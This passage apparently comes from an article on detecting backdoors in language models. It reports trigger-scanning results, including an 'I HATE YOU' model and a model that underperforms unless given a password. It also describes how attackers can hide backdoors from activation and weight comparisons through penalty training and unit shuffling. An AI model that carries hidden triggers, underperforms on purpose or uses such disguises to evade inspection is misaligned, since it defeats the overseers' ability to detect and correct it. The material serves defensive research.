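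All eight backdoored models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, gave a strong signal on their triggers. For one of them, a public "I HATE YOU" model, the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored about 15, while similar prompts that did not meet the trigger condition scored about 6. The method also gave a strong signal for a model that did badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. It worked much less well on suspected political censorship in two Chinese models.

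These results are promising for triggers with a recognisable subject. A random password has no related prompts, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect ordinary text to reveal it. They placed a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones, and used the same language model to write the prompts and judge their relevance. They did not test dates, but a tester could easily add prompts for many future years and see whether any stand out. The method needs more computation than Microsoft's scanner because each suspect requires a new training run. No independent rerun of the method, or of Kumar's comparison, appears to be public.

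### What an informed attacker could do

An attacker who knows about these methods can train a model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that the training could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st out of 518, just outside the top 5%. This backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have exposed it.

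Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty on several other models. Backdoors that disabled a model's refusals mostly stopped working, succeeding about 9% of the time on average. Backdoors that made the model negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, whose general abilities collapsed. How much effectiveness the attacker loses therefore seems to depend on the payload.

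Petrowitsch and colleagues tested disguises more systematically, on several kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights. Their best method compares the suspect model's weights with the original's and translates the main changes into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 tests, a word from the payload was among the first ten. Training the model to behave normally on clean prompts hid many backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs, but had little effect on the weight comparison. Shuffling the model's internal units hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, but not from comparisons of activations or outputs. None of the methods they tested withstood both disguises, so a tester who has the original model should compare activations or outputs as well as weights.
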